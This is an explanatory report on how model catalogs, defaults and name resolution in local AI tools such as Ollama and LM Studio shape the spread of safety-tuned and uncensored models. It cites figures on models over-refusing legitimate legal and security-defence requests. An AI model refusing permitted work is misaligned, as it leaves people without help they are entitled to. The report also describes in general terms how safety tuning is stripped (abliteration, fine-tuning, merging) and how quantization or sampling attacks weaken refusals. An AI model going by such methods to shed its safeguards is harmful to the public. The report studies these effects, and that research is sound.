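# How default model lists in local AI tools affect the spread of safety-tuned and uncensored models

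## Local AI tools, open-weight models and uncensored versions

A local AI tool is a program that downloads an AI model and runs it on the user's own computer. With chatbots such as ChatGPT, the model instead runs on the company's servers, and the user sends it questions over the internet. Ollama and LM Studio are well-known local tools for text, and ComfyUI is a leading one for images and video. These tools can exist because many developers publish their models for anyone to copy. Most of those developers first train the model to decline some requests, such as those for bomb-making instructions. Other people then publish altered copies that seldom decline anything, and the same tools run both versions.

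Someone who opens a local AI tool for the first time usually sees a short list of models, a popularity ranking or a single suggestion. The tool's makers decide what goes on that first screen, so they may influence which kind of model spreads.

### What it means to have the weights

A language model is mostly a very large table of numbers, called weights, which training adjusts until the model gives sensible answers to questions. Anyone who has the file of weights can run the model with a fairly short program on any machine with enough memory. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of the evidence commissioned by the British government and led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, calls a model open-weight if anyone can download its weights. Meta's Llama, Google's Gemma and Alibaba's Qwen are large families of open-weight models. Most such models are not fully open source,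 because their developers do not release the training data and training code.

Memory is the main obstacle to running open-weight models at home. A fairly small model with eight billion weights takes up 16 gigabytes at 16 bits per weight. Quantization stores each weight at lower precision. At 4 bits, the same model takes up about 4 gigabytes and fits on an ordinary laptop. Quantization can make the answers worse, but in *Uncensored AI in the Wild*, a study of altered language models, Sokhansanj (2025) judges the loss tolerable for most practical purposes.

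The provider of a hosted chatbot receives every question and can log it, screen it, close the user's account or replace the model overnight. A local tool sends the question to a program on the same machine and needs no internet connection, so the model's developer never sees the question and cannot stop the exchange. Hosting sites can delete a model, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* considers a real barrier to many casual wrongdoers, but copies on people's own disks remain. A developer who fixes a fault also cannot make anyone install the fixed version. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), published in August, argues for international work on open weights because the risks spread irreversibly after release and the safeguards are relatively easy to remove.

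Running a model locally gives users some privacy, though less than the word "local" suggests. *The Illusion of Local Privacy* (2026) treats local execution as one of several conditions for privacy, because a prompt can still leak through the tool's network interface or remain in memory or in files the application saves.

### Safety tuning and how people undo it

Safety tuning is training that makes a model decline requests its developer considers harmful. In one common method, people judge the model's answers, and further training makes it more likely to give the kind they prefer. The tendency to refuse is stored in the model's weights, along with everything else it has learned, so anyone who can edit the weights can change that tendency. *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (10a Labs, 2026), a survey of who makes and distributes models altered in this way, distinguishes three general methods.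 The first is further training on material without refusals. The second, which practitioners call abliteration, edits the weights directly to suppress the internal signal behind a refusal. The third is merging, which blends the weights of an uncensored model with those of another that has skills people want to add.

The result is an uncensored model, a version of an open-weight model that seldom refuses requests. A jailbreak, by contrast, is a request worded to get a forbidden answer from a model whose safety tuning is intact. Jailbreaks take skill to write and a provider may block them, whereas an uncensored model stays uncensored and anyone can share it. In Sokhansanj's tests, the average share of unsafe requests that models carried out rose from 19.2% to 80.0% after such modifications. Earlier experiments had found little loss of general ability.

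The label "uncensored" is loose. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2025), a study of uncensored models in cybercrime, also applies it to models that developers trained on harmful text to make them produce more of it. A search for "uncensored" can therefore return both models that have only stopped refusing and models made for fraud.

### Why people want a model that does not refuse

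The most ordinary reason to look for an uncensored model is annoyance at refusals. Safety-tuned models turn down some harmless requests because they resemble harmful ones. In the survey behind *Conversational AI as a Catalyst for Informal Learning* (2025), 104 people, 15% of those who used language models for everyday learning, had met a model that was unwilling to answer. Some of those refusals may have been justified. Kucherenko, Brouchoud and colleagues (2026) measured unjustified refusals in *LLMs Prompted for Legal Context Refuse More*. They ran four small models in Ollama and asked for the key information in 1,652 paragraphs from criminal judgments of the Swiss Federal Supreme Court. Meta's Llama 3.1 refused 18.8% of the paragraphs in English, and 69.0% when the request opened with a statement that the user was legal counsel at a national supreme court. Two newer models, Google's Gemma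 4 and Alibaba's Qwen 3, refused at most 0.5% with or without that statement, although Gemma refused more often on a separate set of harmless but alarming-sounding test questions. A lawyer who is tired of refusals may therefore be able to switch to another safety-tuned model instead of an uncensored one, if the tool's model list shows one.

Security workers have a stronger complaint because they routinely handle attackers' material. In *Defensive Refusal Bias*, Campbell, Kale and colleagues (2026) examined 2,390 legitimate requests from a competition in which student teams defend live computer systems against professional attackers. The models refused 12.2% of the requests overall, but 43.8% of those about system hardening (closing off weak points before an attack) and 34.3% of those about analyzing malicious software. Requests with statements such as "I'm on the blue team" (the defenders)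 were refused more often, as were requests in which the Swiss lawyers introduced themselves. These figures may overstate outright refusals by current models, since Campbell and colleagues counted vague, generic answers as refusals and the models date from 2024. The only open-weight model tested, a large Llama, had the lowest refusal rate, at 6.6%, compared with 19.5% for Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Defenders can therefore avoid some refusals by choosing a different model, without altering its safety tuning.

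Public software projects give a rough idea of what else people do with uncensored models. 10a Labs found 1,643 applications on the code-sharing site GitHub that use or recommend one. General chatbots made up 37%, and security tools and document processing 16% each. Another 92 projects were for sexual role-play or stories. 10a Labs classed a quarter of the applications as explicitly malicious, meaning designed for purposes such as hacking or fraud, and the rest as usable for either legitimate or malicious purposes. A language model classified the applications with no human check, and people who simply chat at home don't appear on GitHub, so the proportions are weak evidence of private use.

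*Open AI in the Wild* (Lee, Howison and colleagues, 2026) analysed 134 posts from March 2023 to January 2025, along with their comments, on r/LocalLLaMA, a large Reddit forum for people who run models themselves. Members wanted privacy, a model that would not change or disappear, room to experiment, and a way around what the paper calls "prescriptive censorship". Only the last of these is a reason to want an uncensored model, since a safety-tuned model run locally is just as private. Some people, like the Swiss lawyers, want both privacy and fewer refusals. Confidentiality confines them to small local models, so they cannot turn to a hosted service if the first model they try refuses too much.

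Harmful use also occurs, but it is hard to measure because nobody can monitor private machines. NPR's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'*, from May 2026, reports individual cases. A member of a pro-ISIS chat room claimed to have used an "uncensored" AI to research explosives for an attack on a building. On a cybercrime forum, someone who wanted help with scam calls got a recommendation for a program that removes refusals from models. The article also describes legitimate uses, including simulations of terrorist attacks for the police. Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, who made the program, told NPR that a very small set of companies otherwise decides what is acceptable, but others dispute this view.

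### The tools and who uses them

Hugging Face, a website where companies and individuals upload models, is the main public repository. Sokhansanj calls it the predominant platform for distributing language models, especially uncensored ones. A person with some programming skill can download a model from there and run it directly. Local AI tools are for people who would rather not do this. Lee and colleagues list the steep learning curve and fragmented software among the things that deter people from open models.

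Ollama's first users were developers. One typed command downloads a model and starts it, and other programs can then send it requests. According to The Next Web's *Ollama raises $65M as its open-model runner hits nearly 9M developers*, from July 2026, the company counts 8.9 million developers a month, about twice as many as in January, and has a staff of 14. It also rents out its own servers for models too large for a home computer, so Ollama users no longer always run models locally. Ollama also has a desktop app for Mac and Windows, but Linux users get only the command line, as Brethof AI's *Ollama CLI review* noted in October 2026.

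LM Studio is a desktop application with a chat window and built-in model search, suited to people who don't want to type commands. It is free for both personal and work use. According to its own announcements, LM Studio has recently added a phone app, hosted models and an agent called Bionic that carries out tasks for the user. Jan is a similar open-source program that can work offline or with hosted models. OpenAlternative, a directory of open-source software, lists 5.7 million downloads for Jan.

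GPT4All, an early program of the same type from the company Nomic, seems to have stalled. The latest code change listed by Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source projects, is from 19 March 2025. That listing dates from 2025, so development may have resumed since. Nomic's *Your Private and Local AI Chatbot* still offers the program to developers, teams and "AI power-users".

Artists and studios use ComfyUI to chain together models and processing steps for images, video, 3D objects and sound. The company reported 4 million users and more than 150,000 downloads a day when it announced new funding in April 2026. The totals for these tools can't be compared with one another because some count monthly developers, some count downloads and some count users. All the figures for Ollama and ComfyUI come from the companies themselves.

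More people are likely to start using local AI tools. In February 2026 Hugging Face joined forces with the team behind llama.cpp, the engine inside LM Studio and a common way to run compressed models on home computers. In the announcement, which Simon Willison (2026) quoted on his blog, they promised to simplify how "casual users" get and run local models. These users have the least reason to look beyond the models listed on the first screen.

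### Listing, ordering and preselection

A tool's makers can influence the choice of model in three ways, which are easy to run together.

**Listing** is the decision to show or host a model at all. LM Studio lists "Staff Picks" in its app and on its website, and Qwen's guide *LM Studio* notes that Qwen models often appear there. Models outside the picks are still available, and Hugging Face's *GGUF usage with LM Studio* explains that users can search for any model in the app or paste in its Hugging Face address. Listing therefore affects how easily users can get a model and whether they hear of it at all.

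**Ordering** is the decision about what comes first. The same Hugging Face guide sends prospective LM Studio users to a page of models sorted by "trending". Earlier users, rather than anyone at LM Studio, put the top models there, and each new visitor who takes one may help keep it there.

**Preselection** determines what a user gets without choosing. Version 0.7.6 of Jan presented its makers' own model, Jan V3, to new users as the recommended default, according to AlternativeTo's *Jan.ai*. Preselection can also cover smaller choices, as in LM Studio, which highlights one quantization level as right for the user's hardware and fills in the settings for loading the model.

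A model can gain from one form of placement and lose from another. A tool may list an uncensored model but rank it low and never suggest it to beginners. Or the model may be missing from the staff picks but still top a popularity ranking because its users download it so often.

Download counts alone are not enough to determine whether a tool's model list influenced demand, demand influenced the list, or neither. If an uncensored model is among the most downloaded in a tool, people may have chosen it because they saw it listed, or they may have come looking for it and the tool's makers listed it because so many had asked.

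The effect of a default list depends largely on how many users already know what kind of model they want. Someone who wants explicit fiction or help with a scam will search for an uncensored model, and leaving such models off the list delays that person by a few minutes. A user who wants a letter rewritten will take the first model listed and may never find out what it refuses. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that many users have neither the skill nor the incentive to remove a model's safeguards. Listing a ready-made uncensored model makes the skill unnecessary but doesn't supply the incentive. Other users' preferences depend on which model they try first. A court clerk who starts with Llama 3.1 may look for an uncensored version after a week of refusals, while a colleague who starts with Qwen 3 never feels the need.

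How much of the mix of safety-tuned and uncensored models comes from what the makers of these tools list, put first and preselect, and how much from what users wanted anyway?

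## How released weights become an entry in a tool's list

In March 2025 Google released Gemma 3, a family of open-weight models in several sizes. The version with four billion weights is in both Ollama's library and LM Studio's catalog, but users of either tool normally get a compressed copy rather than Google's original files. Most of the choices that determine which copy they get are made before they see anything. Someone converts Google's files, and someone decides to list the model. The tool then matches what the user clicks or types to one particular file.

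### Conversion

Developers usually publish weights at 16 bits each in a format called safetensors, which suits people who write their own software. Most local AI tools instead read GGUF, the native format of the llama.cpp engine. LM Studio has called GGUF the de facto standard for compressed language models. Macs can also use MLX, a format named after the Apple software that runs it. LM Studio supports both GGUF and MLX.

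To convert a model, someone runs one program that rewrites the weights in the GGUF format and another that lowers their precision. Neither program trains the model further, so a safety-tuned model should still decline much the same requests. Uncensored models need the same conversion to run in the same tools.

A converted file is useless until llama.cpp supports the model's internal design. LM Studio Community noted on the download page for its converted Gemma, *gemma-3-4b-it-GGUF*, that early users needed the newest version of the engine, which was still in beta. LM Studio then has to build that version into its app. LM Studio (2026) announced support for Ministral, Rnj-1 and FunctionGemma in its January 2026 release notes, and all three are now in its catalog. Curators can therefore choose only from models that programmers have already added support for.

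People can also import a model themselves. Ollama lets users import a GGUF file in three steps: they write a short text file that gives its location, run a command that registers the model under a name, and run another that starts it. Ollama can also import safetensors files, so it's possible to use a model that nobody has converted. But the user has to know that the model exists, download the full-size files (about 8 gigabytes for the four-billion-weight Gemma) and follow a separate guide. Few people who have just installed a chat program are likely to do that.

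Some developers publish their own GGUF files. For many other models, third-party accounts called repackagers convert the weights into formats that local tools can run. When LM Studio launched a Community Models page on Hugging Face, it brought in a prolific repackager known as Bartowski to help curate it. The aim was to provide GGUF files for "new & noteworthy" models as soon as possible.

Users can download Bartowski's conversion of Gemma 3 at 3, 4, 6 or 8 bits per weight. The download page has ready-made instructions for nine programs, including LM Studio, Jan and Ollama, and all the instructions that specify a precision use the same 4-bit version. One upload can therefore supply the users of many tools, and this one was downloaded 69,876 times in a month.

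### The most downloaded account on Hugging Face

*Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) measures how much traffic passes through repackagers. It draws on Hugging Face's complete weekly download history from June 2020 to August 2025 and analyses the 851,000 models with at least 200 downloads. Among models created in the last year of that period, one account, lmstudio-community, accounted for 16.4% of all downloads, far more than any company that trains models. The table shows five of the ten leading accounts.

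| Account | What it publishes | Share of downloads |
|---|---|---|
| lmstudio-community | Language models converted for LM Studio | 16.4% |
| deepseek-ai | DeepSeek's own models | 9.6% |
| comfy | Image and video models repackaged for ComfyUI | 5.4% |
| Qwen | Alibaba's own models | 4.6% |
| mlx-community | Models converted for Apple's MLX | 2.6% |

Since 2020, lmstudio-community has come sixth with 4.0%, behind Google but ahead of OpenAI. Its rise fits a wider shift toward quantized models. Longpre and colleagues found that, in a sample of the most popular models, their share of downloads rose from 1.1% in 2023 to 12.2% in 2025.

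The ranking credits each download to the account that uploaded the file, so Alibaba gets no credit when someone downloads lmstudio-community's copy of a Qwen model. In other analyses, Longpre and colleagues credit such downloads to the original developer. The percentages also cover every kind of model, including image generators and small models that sort or search text. Among language models alone, lmstudio-community's share was probably higher.

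No single model accounts for the figure. None of the account's uploads was among the ten most downloaded models of that year, and the tenth had 0.8% of downloads. The account's 16.4% must therefore have come from at least 20 uploads, with people returning to it for different models.

Being listed in a popular tool's catalog would increase lmstudio-community's downloads, but so would being first to publish a working conversion. If it is often first, people may find its files through Hugging Face's search and never open LM Studio. Some of the downloads also come from users of Jan, Ollama and other programs that can run the files.

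Longpre and colleagues compare repackagers to cloud providers in conventional computing and argue that repackagers influence which models typical users can get. That seems right for a model whose developer publishes only full-size files, but it is less clear for a famous model. Someone who wanted Qwen 3 and received lmstudio-community's copy would probably have found another copy if that account had not existed. The account affects the balance between safety-tuned and uncensored models only if it leads people to models they weren't looking for or leaves out models they would otherwise have taken.

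### From a catalog entry to a file

LM Studio's catalog sends people to lmstudio-community through files that most of them will never see. According to LM Studio's *Introduction to model.yaml*, each model in the catalog is a short text file containing a name, a description, some settings and a list of places where the app can download the weights.

The worked example in that guide is Qwen3 8B, whose catalog name is qwen/qwen3-8b. The file lists three versions under that name, one in GGUF and two in MLX at 4 and 8 bits. The only source it gives for all three is the lmstudio-community account on Hugging Face, although the catalog name looks like the address of an Alibaba upload. A user who clicks on the entry therefore downloads the repackager's copy, and the download presumably counts toward the repackager's total.

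Willison (2025) found the same arrangement in June 2025. The catalog entry for Mistral Small 3.2 was listed under its developer's name but pointed to a single GGUF file in lmstudio-community. He noted that the format allows for other providers, so LM Studio could edit a few lines to send users to the developer's own files, or anyone else's, without changing the name they click on.

These combined entries can explain only part of the 16.4%, because LM Studio (2025) introduced them in a release dated 27 May 2025, about three months before the end of the year that Longpre and colleagues measured. Staff Picks existed before then, and LM Studio was already promoting the account through its Community Models program, but how the older entries were linked to their files is less well documented.

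LM Studio Community describes its contents as models quantized and uploaded "by the LM Studio community, for the LM Studio community". Its members include Bartowski and LM Studio's founder, Yagil Burowski, although the account's name suggests a group of volunteers. The company that makes the list is therefore also involved in the account that supplies the files, which makes it easier to have a conversion ready when a new entry appears.

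The app also influences which precision users choose within an entry. LM Studio's *Download an LLM* advises people to choose a 4-bit version or higher if their machine can run it. Those who don't know what that means can take the version that the app highlights for their hardware. Since LM Studio 0.3.28, users who have downloaded several versions of a staff-picked model can set which one loads by default.

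### Who decides what goes on the list

LM Studio's staff choose the models in its catalog, as the label "Staff Pick" implies, but the *Model Catalog* gives no selection criteria. The nearest thing to a criterion is the phrase "new & noteworthy" from the launch of Community Models, and LM Studio did not explain there what makes a model noteworthy.

In October 2026 the catalog had 52 entries, none of them labelled uncensored. Nearly all came from the organizations that trained them, such as Google, Alibaba, Nvidia or Mistral. One exception was Bonsai, PrismML's heavily compressed version of a Qwen model. The catalog lists models roughly from newest to oldest. This order put three very large models that LM Studio rents out on its own servers at the top, so a visitor had to pass them to reach the first downloadable model, a new Qwen.

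Ollama's library is older, longer and much more mixed. Ollama gives each entry a name, a line or two of description, the available sizes and the number of pulls, but no reason for its inclusion. The library holds models from large companies and many adaptations by small teams and individuals, such as Zephyr, OpenHermes and a "companion assistant" called Samantha. At least six entries have the word "uncensored" in their name or description. The library also includes the guard models Llama Guard 3 and ShieldGemma, which check other models' inputs and outputs for harmful content.

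Ollama's selection rule, whatever it is, therefore does not exclude uncensored models. LM Studio may have a rule against them, or its catalog may lack them because it mostly takes new releases from the original developers. Uncensored models are nearly always adaptations, and a catalog chosen that way will contain few adaptations of any kind. LM Studio has no blanket ban on adaptations, since it has listed some, such as Hermes 3, a version of Llama by Nous Research.

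Age may also explain some of the difference. Ollama had last updated five of the six library entries that carry the word "uncensored" about two years earlier. They include adaptations of Llama 2 and of Microsoft's Phi-2, which few people would choose today on quality alone. Ollama may be keeping entries it found acceptable in 2023 rather than actively looking for uncensored models to add.

The "Staff Pick" label is also a weaker assurance than it seems. On the download page for the converted Gemma 3, LM Studio states that it does not endorse the models in the program, may not monitor or control them, and holds each model's creator responsible for it. It also warns that the models can produce offensive or harmful content. Companies write such disclaimers to limit their liability, and the staff may well test models before picking them. But the catalog page includes no promise of a safety review,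 so newcomers can only guess whether one took place.

Ollama and LM Studio also order their lists differently. Ollama's library page lists models from most to fewest pulls, which favors older models. In 2026 the top entry was Llama 3.1, which Meta released in 2024 and Ollama still described as "a new state-of-the-art model". Gemma 4 and Qwen 3.5, both far newer, were well below it.

This ordering could affect how many people become dissatisfied with safety-tuned models. In the tests on Swiss court judgments, Llama 3.1 refused far more often than Gemma 4 or Qwen 3. A newcomer who takes the first entry on Ollama's page gets Llama 3.1. LM Studio's catalog listed no Llama models by October 2026.

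LM Studio also ranks its most downloaded, starred and forked items. A small version of Gemma 4, called E4B, is first, followed by the smaller of OpenAI's two gpt-oss models. The Gemma 4 family comes in several sizes, but *gemma-4-e4b* accounts for 7 million of the 8.7 million downloads the catalog shows for the whole family. Users may have chosen it because it needs only 6 gigabytes of memory, but its placement in the app could also explain its lead.

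### What a new user meets first

LM Studio's guide sends new users to the app's Discover tab, where they can "pick one of the curated options" or search. Users with no model in mind will presumably pick a curated option. Similarly, according to LM Studio's *lms get*, the command-line download command shows staff picks when the user does not name a model.

Jan has gone further and preselected its makers' own model. A company that makes both the model and the tool has an interest in that choice, though it also knows its model best and can test it thoroughly with the app.

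Ollama's quickstart gives new users a command to copy, which installs a model without showing them a list. An earlier version included the command "ollama run llama3.2", which runs a Meta model. By February 2026, Ollama (2026) had replaced this with "ollama run gemma3", which downloads the four-billion-weight version of Google's Gemma 3 as a 3.3-gigabyte file.

Both versions of the quickstart continue with a table of example models. The earlier table had 20 rows, mostly for different sizes of Llama, Gemma and Phi. Llama 2 Uncensored had its own row, with a command to copy, between Code Llama and the image-reading model LLaVA. Only its name indicated that it differed from the others in what it would refuse.

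### What Ollama fills in

A full model name in Ollama has four parts: the registry, which is the server that holds the files; the account that published the model; the model's own name; and a tag, which labels one variant. The command "ollama run llama3.2" includes only the model's own name, so Ollama fills in the other three parts before it downloads anything.

1. **The registry.** Ollama assumes its own. The same model may be available from Meta or from a dozen repackagers on Hugging Face, but Ollama does not look there.

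2. **The account.** Ollama assumes one called "library", which holds its official list. The user has now accepted the version that Ollama chose to host, without having typed the name of any publisher.

3. **The tag.** Ollama assumes "latest". The word suggests the newest version, but it is only the name of a tag, and Ollama decides which variant it points to. For Llama 3.2 it points to the version with three billion weights. Anyone who wants the smaller one, with one billion, has to type "llama3.2:1b".

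4. **The precision.** This comes with the tag. The file for the default Llama 3.2 is 2.0 gigabytes, which works out at roughly five bits per weight instead of the original 16. People who want a different precision can ask for it in the tag. Ollama's *API* documentation gives the example "orca-mini:3b-q4_1", where the last part specifies a type of 4-bit compression.

Ollama 0.9.0 had the first three defaults in its source code, and Ollama's developer documentation lists the same three. The library has 63 tags for Llama 3.2, so a user who types only the model's name skips 62 alternatives, most likely without knowing there are any.

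Ollama evidently chooses default sizes that will run on an ordinary computer. In the earlier quickstart, the commands without a tag fetched models with 1.4 to 11 billion weights. The default was the larger of two sizes for Llama 3.2, the smallest of three for Llama 3.1 and the middle one for Gemma 2. Ollama recommended at least 8 gigabytes of memory for models with seven billion weights. Most users would probably have picked a similar size if asked.

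The weights behind a name can also change. Ollama's entry for "mistral" describes a model "updated to version 0.3", and the entry for "dolphin-mistral", one of the uncensored models, mentions an update to version 2.8. Two people who typed the same name a year apart may therefore have different weights. A downloaded copy stays the same until its owner runs the download command again, which fetches whatever has changed. No developer can force a fix onto people's machines, but Ollama can put a fix, or a version that refuses more or less, under an existing name, and it will reach new users and anyone who updates.

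Users have to type more to get a model from outside the official library. In Ollama's own tests of how it reads model names, a name with one slash, such as "somebody/llama3.2", points to the account "somebody" on Ollama's registry. Ollama can also fetch files from Hugging Face if the user starts the name with Hugging Face's address. Italics in the table mark what Ollama fills in.

| What the user types | Registry | Account | Tag |
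|---|---|---|---|
| llama3.2 | *Ollama* | *library* | *latest* |
| llama3.2:1b | *Ollama* | *library* | 1b |
| somebody/llama3.2 | *Ollama* | somebody | *latest* |
| Hugging Face's address, then lmstudio-community/gemma-3-4b-it-GGUF:Q4_K_M | Hugging Face | lmstudio-community | Q4_K_M |

The extra typing is a small obstacle for anyone who has found the full name on a forum and can paste it. It keeps everyone else from accidentally getting a stranger's altered copy, uncensored or otherwise, because a bare name such as "llama3.2" never leads to a personal account. This gives some protection against tampered files and against surprises in what a model will say.

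The same rule helps any uncensored model in Ollama's official library. The command "ollama run llama2-uncensored" needs no account name, just like the command for Llama 3.2. To run an uncensored version of a newer model that an individual has uploaded, the user must first find the uploader's account name. The lookup rule favors models in Ollama's library over all others, so how much it favors safety tuning depends on which models Ollama admits.

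Such defaults also reach people who have never typed a command. Ollama's earlier guide lists well over a hundred programs that connect to Ollama, including note-taking apps, code editors and Discord chatbots. These programs send a model name with each request, and Ollama's documentation uses "llama3.2" in its examples. If a programmer leaves that name in the finished product, everyone who installs it gets the version Ollama has chosen for that name, the three-billion-weight model at the preset precision, unless they change the setting.

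### Searching beyond the list

LM Studio handles a name differently because it searches all of Hugging Face. Its typed command works similarly. If the command finds an exact match, it automatically selects that model and a precision, unless the user has asked to see all the options. Otherwise, it lists the results and waits for the user to choose.

*Using the LM Studio Command Line Interface (CLI)*, a chapter of an online Leanpub book, prints the results of one such search, for "llama-3.2" with a limit of six results. LM Studio found no exact match and offered five models marked "Staff Pick", with Hermes 3 at the top and four versions of Meta's own Llama 3.2 below it. The sixth model came from a personal account, DavidAU, and its long name included the words "Dark-Champion", "uncensored" and "abliterated".

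The author had not asked for an uncensored model. LM Studio's catalog has no entries labelled uncensored, but its search can show an uncensored model to someone who only wanted a small Llama. Ollama's library has several entries with that label, but users have to open the library or already know a name to find them. Someone who types "llama3.2" into Ollama downloads the official version directly, without seeing an uncensored one.

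The order of those six results still matters. LM Studio had put the cursor on the first one, so pressing Enter would have downloaded a staff pick. The uncensored model was last, and it was the only result without a label from LM Studio's staff. Its name would put off many beginners, but it would attract users whose current model keeps refusing their requests, and they would see it when they searched for that model.

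## The safety-relevant settings that arrive with a listed model

The command "ollama run llama2-uncensored" downloads the model's weights along with the text that Ollama will wrap around every question, a rule for when an answer should end, and two legal documents. The user does not choose these additions, and some of them can affect what a model refuses.

### What is in the llama2-uncensored entry

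Ollama describes the entry as an uncensored Llama 2 model by George Sung and Jarrad Hope. The table lists what comes with the smaller of the model's two sizes.

| Part | Content | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | 6.74 billion, in a 4-bit format called Q4_0 (3.8 gigabytes) | Produce the answers |
| Template | One heading for the human's message and one for the response | Shows the model where the question ends and its answer begins |
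| Stop words | The same two headings | Tell Ollama when to end the answer |
| System prompt | None shown | Would give the model standing instructions |
| Legal texts | Meta's Llama 2 license and acceptable-use policy | Set terms for the user |

Stop words only mark the end of a turn, though the term may suggest a list of forbidden topics. A language model continues whatever text it has, so after answering it may write the user's next question too. If it writes the heading for a new human message, Ollama cuts the answer off there.

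The legal texts don't affect the model's answers. According to Ollama's *Modelfile Reference*, the template combines the system prompt, the user's message and the model's response. The license is in a separate field, so it is never part of the model's input. Under the policy, which Ollama also attaches to *llama2:7b*, Meta's ordinary Llama 2, users agree not to use the model, or let others use it, to break the law. Safety tuning backs up some of those prohibitions in Meta's chat version of Llama 2, but in the uncensored version they depend on users following a policy that few will have read.

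Ollama's sample request for the model is a recipe for "dangerously spicy mayo", presumably because an over-cautious model might balk at the first word.

A user can see most of these settings on the model's web page or print them with the command "ollama show --modelfile". To change them permanently, the user writes a new Modelfile, the short text file that defines an entry, and saves the result under another name. This is easy for a programmer, but most newcomers will keep the settings that came with the model.

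### Compression level

Whoever prepares the model file sets its compression level. Ollama does not compress GGUF files on import, so the converter's choice stands. Ollama's own library uses 4 bits by default and offers other levels under other tags, according to its page for an older model, Nous Hermes. For example, *llama2-uncensored:7b-chat-q5_1* is a 5-bit file of 5.1 gigabytes with the same template, stop words and legal texts as the default version. In LM Studio, the effective default is the version the app highlights for the user's hardware. In both tools, the digit after the Q in a GGUF label gives the number of bits.

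Users can therefore easily see a model's compression level, but not whether compression has changed what the model refuses. Ferrara (2026) warns in *The Model You Audit Is Not the Model You Ship* that developers evaluate a model at full precision, while the compressed copy people use is rarely rechecked.

So far, the evidence on the GGUF files that most local tools run is fairly reassuring at 4 bits and above. For *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization*, Kadadekar (2026) compressed six models of up to about seven billion weights and gave them harmful requests from AdvBench, a standard test set. An AI judge decided which answers were refusals. The table shows the largest change in any model's refusal rate, in either direction.

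| Format | Bits | Largest change in refusals (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| GGUF Q8_0 | 8 | 2.6 |
| GGUF Q6_K | 6 | 1.8 |
| GGUF Q5_K_M | 5 | 2.7 |
| GGUF Q4_K_M | 4 | 2.7 |
| GGUF Q3_K_S | 3 | 8.2 |
| GGUF Q2_K | 2 | 16.4 |
| GPTQ | 4 | 51.4 |
| AWQ | 4 | 56.8 |

GPTQ and AWQ are alternative compression methods whose files differ from the GGUF files that Ollama and LM Studio normally download. Both use 4 bits, as Q4_K_M does, so the number of bits alone is a poor guide to safety. Users may not notice weaker safety from the quality of the answers, either. The AWQ copy of the smallest Llama refused far fewer harmful requests than the original but scored higher on one measure of text quality.

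Kadadekar still rejected one of the six Q4_K_M files after further safety checks, and did not test Q4_0, the format of llama2-uncensored. This omission hardly matters for llama2-uncensored, which already refuses few requests, but Ollama also uses Q4_0 for other old entries, including Nous Hermes.

MLX files, which LM Studio offers to Mac users, are a less settled case. Kaya (2026), in *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?*, compared three models of three to four billion weights with their 4-bit MLX copies. On 400 jailbreak prompts, Llama 3.2 carried out 45.0% of the requests at full precision and 34.8% at 4 bits. The 4-bit copy also refused more harmless requests written in the style of a jailbreak, so it was not simply safer.

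The 4-bit copy of Qwen 2.5, by contrast, gave harmful answers more often than the full-precision model, but only in a harsher test. Kaya supplied the first eight tokens (words or parts of words) of a compliant answer to each of 562 harmful requests and let the model continue. An AI judge found harmful content in 18.0% of the full-precision model's answers and 24.2% of the 4-bit copy's. The increase was larger under Kaya's own labels, at 19.4 percentage points, but with a wide margin of error. Qwen 3 showed no significant change in either test.

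None of the 8-bit copies showed a significant change after statistical correction. Kaya tried two models in the Q4_K_M format, Llama 3.2 and Qwen 2.5, and neither showed a significant change after correction. This agrees with Kadadekar's result for Q4_K_M.

Whether a 4-bit copy behaves differently from the original model depends on the pattern of its rounding errors as well as their size. When Kaya altered the original weights by random amounts as large as those errors, the effects averaged out to roughly zero. Reversing the real errors tended to reverse the change in behaviour. Each compressed copy has its own pattern of errors, and LM Studio's entry for Qwen3 8B offers GGUF and MLX files under one name, so two people who pick that entry on different computers could get models that refuse slightly different things. Kaya did not test those files.

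Results for other compression methods are just as mixed:

- Kharinaev, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating the Impact of Quantization Methods on the Safety and Reliability*, asked Llama 3.1 8B 1,067 difficult safety questions. It gave safe answers to 93.1% of them at full precision, and to between 84.4% and 93.3% at 4 bits, depending on the method. The method that left Llama unharmed cost Mistral 7B the most, about eight percentage points.
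- *Preserving Fairness and Safety in Quantized LLMs Through Critical Weight Protection* (2026) reports almost no change for Gemma 7B on English jailbreak prompts with four of five compression methods. It gave safe answers 92.9% of the time before compression, 93.7% with AWQ and 93.4% with GPTQ. The fifth method, SmoothQuant, broke the model, and 99.8% of its answers were invalid, neither safe nor unsafe. Llama 3.1 8B fell from 83.3% to 80.6% with AWQ, which is within the variation between runs.

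The null results for several methods make it hard to accept the conclusion of *The Privacy and Security Risks of Edge LLM Optimization* (2026) that compression "systematically degrades guardrails". The paper describes a model that refused a request at 16 bits and wrote a complete attack at 4 bits. A single changed answer is weak evidence, because in Kaya's tests the judge's verdict changed on 3% to 10% of requests even for 8-bit copies, about equally often in each direction.

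Compression also reduces safety much less than deliberately removing refusals does. In tests by Kharinaev and colleagues, an uncensored copy of Llama 3.1 at full precision gave safe answers to 63.3% of the questions, while the worst 4-bit copy of the ordinary model gave safe answers to 84.4%. A safety-tuned model run at its preset compression level therefore still refuses most harmful requests.

Sampling settings may matter more than compression for some models. The best known is temperature, which controls how random the choice of each word is. *Q-resafe* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) found that Llama 2's chat version carried out 0.3% of harmful requests in an ordinary test. In an attack that exploits sampling settings, with the temperature at 0.95, it carried out 29.8% without compression and 42.4% after 4-bit AWQ compression. Ollama's preset temperature is 0.8, and llama2-uncensored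 does not change it. In LM Studio, the maker of a catalog entry can include sampling settings, as in the Qwen3 8B entry.

### Prompt template

A chat model learns from conversations in which special markers separate the user's words from its own. The template puts the same markers around each new message. In LM Studio, the template normally comes from the model file, as LM Studio's *Prompt Template* explains, so the person who built the file chooses it. In Ollama, the template is part of the model's entry.

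The template for llama2-uncensored adds only the two headings and a system prompt, if there is one. The headings match the format used in the model's further training, which its makers describe on the model card reproduced in Hugging Face's *llama2_7b_chat_uncensored-GGUF*. The short template is therefore not a sign that someone removed a safety feature.

Templates can also add words that the user never sees. Llama 3.2's template can insert a date, and Kaya had to hold that date constant to keep the test runs comparable.

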